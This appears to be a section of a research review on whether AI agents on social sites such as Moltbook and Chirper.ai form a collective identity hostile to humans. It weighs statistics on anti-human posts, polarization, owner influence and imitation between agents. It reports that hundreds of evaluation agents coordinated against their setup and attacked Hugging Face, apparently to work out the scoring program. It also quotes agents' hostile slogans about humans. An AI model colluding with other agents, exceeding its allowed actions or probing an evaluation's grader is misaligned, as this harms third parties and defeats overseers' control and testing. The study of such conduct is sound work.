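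Such claims appeared in 3.0 percent of ordinary posts and 11.9 percent of posts about court rulings, regulation and similar events. This difference is weak evidence for rejection-identification, in which legal restrictions would make agents think of themselves as a group. Only 26 of the 227 authors made any such claim, and two of them made 44 percent of the total. One author wrote nearly half of the claims about legal events. When Cha and Kim adjusted for characteristics of the authors and posts, the effect of legal events was no longer significant (p = 0.11). Legal events are also a poor measure of rejection, since a ruling can go in an AI system's favour. The 3.0 percent figure may itself be too high, because a second model confirmed only 19 of 50 claims that the first had identified.

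Criticism of humans was much less concentrated, with the ten most prolific authors writing 14 percent of the generalizations that Xu and colleagues found. So quite a few agents criticized humans, but very few spoke for agents as a group. The posts by those few drew no more comments than other posts about the same kinds of events, so other agents did not rally to support them.

Agents might instead feel attached to their own submolts. Xu and colleagues tested this by calculating what share of an author's earlier activity had been in the submolt where each post appeared. Outsiders' posts on Moltbook got more comments, whereas members of human forums often respond less warmly to outsiders. Outsiders' posts also tended to be longer, and the most popular ones often ended with a question. When the researchers compared each author's posts only with that author's own average, familiarity with the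 submolt was not consistently related to feedback.

Researchers found little evidence that agents consistently reject outsiders, but they excluded anyone with fewer than five earlier contributions, the newcomers a closed community would be most likely to reject. Counting comments also doesn't distinguish insults from welcomes.

Agents on Moltbook seem to form few ties, which are part of what questionnaires on group identification measure. Li found that when one agent had commented on another's post, the second had commented on one of the first agent's posts in about 1 percent of cases, compared with 20 to 30 percent in human networks. Spam accounts that commented on thousands of strangers' posts probably lowered the agents' figure.

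### Clustering and polarization on Chirper.ai

Chirper.ai, which opened in April 2023, is an older site for AI agents that works like X. *Are you in a Masquerade?* (2023) explains that a person creates each account and describes its identity, and a language model then decides what to post and whom to follow. In *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics*, Hashemi and Macy (2026) analyzed 7 million posts by 32,000 of these agents over about a year.

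Like people, the agents clustered with others who resembled them. Posts by agents in the same part of the network were 1.22 times as similar as posts by agents from different parts, and agents were about 1.9 times as likely to follow similar agents as random ones. Such clustering can occur without group identity. *Gender Dynamics and Homophily in a Social Network of LLM Agents* (2026) notes that the site ran its agents on several language models. Two agents on the same model probably write alike, and they may just like each other's style.

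Humans were the seventh most popular topic, with hashtags that included #KillAllHumans and #SaveHumanity. Hashemi and Macy scored each post about humans as −1 (negative), 0 or 1 (positive) and averaged the scores for each agent. The averages clustered near −1 and 1, which they interpret as two opposing camps. Some of that pattern may come from the scoring, since an agent that wrote only one post about humans could only average −1, 0 or 1.

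They also classified 1,678 agents as liberal and 310 as conservative, and compared the site with human networks. The two clustering measures in the table would be 0 if agents ignored a trait when deciding whom to follow and 1 if they followed only others who shared it.

| Measure | Chirper.ai | Human networks |
|---|---|---|
| Political polarization | 0.78 | 0.33 to 0.42 |
| Clustering by political side | 0.13 | 0.58 |
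| Clustering by use of toxic language | 0.06 | 0.13 to 0.15 |

The agents were more polarized than people but much less inclined to stick to their own side. Hashemi and Macy left out agents without a clear political leaning, which may have raised the polarization score. The weak clustering is harder to attribute to the study's method, and it suggests that an agent can write fiercely partisan posts without seeking out fellow partisans, whereas people who do one usually do the other.

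### Instructions from owners

Every agent on these sites has a human owner, who can write its posts or tell it what to believe. This is the most serious problem with treating the posts as evidence about AI systems.

On Chirper.ai, the description an owner wrote for an agent predicted fairly well whether it would favour or oppose humans. A program using only these descriptions scored 80 out of a possible 100, and adding the posts and opinions of an agent's neighbours raised the score only to 83. Topics such as #KillAllHumans and #AIRights had little in common with those in the descriptions, so agents seem to have introduced them themselves, but an agent's assigned character mostly determined which side it took.

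The problem is worse on Moltbook. Li writes that security researchers found its database unprotected shortly after the site launched. About 17,000 human accounts controlled the 1.5 million agents the site claimed to have, and people could post as any agent.

Li used the timing of posts to estimate how often people intervened. The software behind most of the agents activates them at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more, so an agent left alone should post fairly regularly. Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts by their average length. Gaps of 3, 4, 4 and 5 hours give a value of 0.18, while gaps of half an hour, half an hour, 1 hour and 14 hours give 1.44, although both sets average 4 hours. Among 9,838 agents with at least five posts, Li classified the 15.3 percent with values below 0.5 as autonomous and the 54.8 percent with values above 1.0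 as under human influence.

The site then went offline for 44 hours, and owners had to log their agents in again. Afterward, the share of anti-human posts fell by a factor of seven. Li concludes that people had been responsible for most of them.

That conclusion is plausible, but timing is a crude measure. An agent may post irregularly because it finds little worth answering on some days. Li's other possible signs of human involvement, such as promotional language, were not significantly related to timing. Li also gives conflicting accounts of the restart, saying in one place that agents under human control return first because someone has to log them in, and in another that autonomous agents return first because they need no such help. The agent that wrote the first anti-human post had a value of 0.88, in the ambiguous range. Interest in shocking posts may also have faded by February, regardless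 of who was writing them.

The method also misses influence from an agent's initial setup. An owner can write "you resent humans" in the agent's personality file once, and the agent will then post its resentment on a regular schedule. Some of the language also came from the site itself. Many agents wrote about "my human", a phrase that appeared in Moltbook's own instructions, which suggested that agents share something they had helped their human with. One agent interviewed for *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026) described itself as its user's agent, "not an independent voice".

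Milder criticism of humans may depend less on such staging. The share of generalizations that were negative stayed about the same until the data ended in April, long after the shutdown. But the number of negative generalizations could have fallen a lot even though their share did not.

### Copying between agents

Agents also imitate one another. *MoltNet* (2026), a study of 148,000 agents on Moltbook, found that they adopted each community's typical post format. Agents moved further from their assigned characters after other agents upvoted their posts. Hostile posts early in a discussion led to more conflict in later replies, though agents seldom escalated quarrels and tended to drop out of them.

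*Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks* (Ben chaabane, Herath and Shrestha, 2026) found that, among almost 2.9 million posts, negative ones attracted more replies, but the replies were mostly neutral. A hostile opening post can make conflict more common even if most replies stay calm.

Xu and colleagues looked at dehumanizing words such as "meatbags". Of 36 posts that used them and received comments, 11 had a comment that repeated the language, and in 5 of these, the commenter had never used it before. These numbers are small, and an agent may repeat a word from the post it is answering without having any view of its own about humans.

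Copying makes it hard to know how many independent cases there are. Li found 118 identical posts that read "Karma for Karma - AI Agents United - No more humans". They were spam from accounts with very irregular timing, and the opening words suggest that the aim was to trade upvotes, but a keyword count would record them as hostility to humans. But people also learn group attitudes from each other. In the experiment by Greijdanus and colleagues, talking about hostility between two groups made members identify more with their own. If agents came to identify with other AIs in the same way, copying would be part of the process, and observational data alone could not distinguish identification from mere repetition.

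### Cooperation in the Hugging Face incident

Agents can also act together outside social media sites. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately on a cybersecurity evaluation began exchanging messages, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Emergent Discrimination and Polarization in Multi-Agent Systems* (Caticha, Sant'Ana and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agents adopted goals from one another and at times described themselves as "collective".

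Three researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published their findings in August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, METR found that the agents' apparent motive was to understand how the evaluation's scoring program worked. Seven percent of the transcripts METR examined were spoofed, according to noze, so what the agents wrote about their aims is imperfect evidence.

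A motive of that kind concerns the task and involves no grievance against humans. The agents had a shared problem and a way to discuss it, which may be enough to explain why some of them called themselves a collective. In the 1989 experiment by Gaertner and colleagues, most students in the merged sessions also came to see six people as one group after working on a joint task, though nobody had rejected them.
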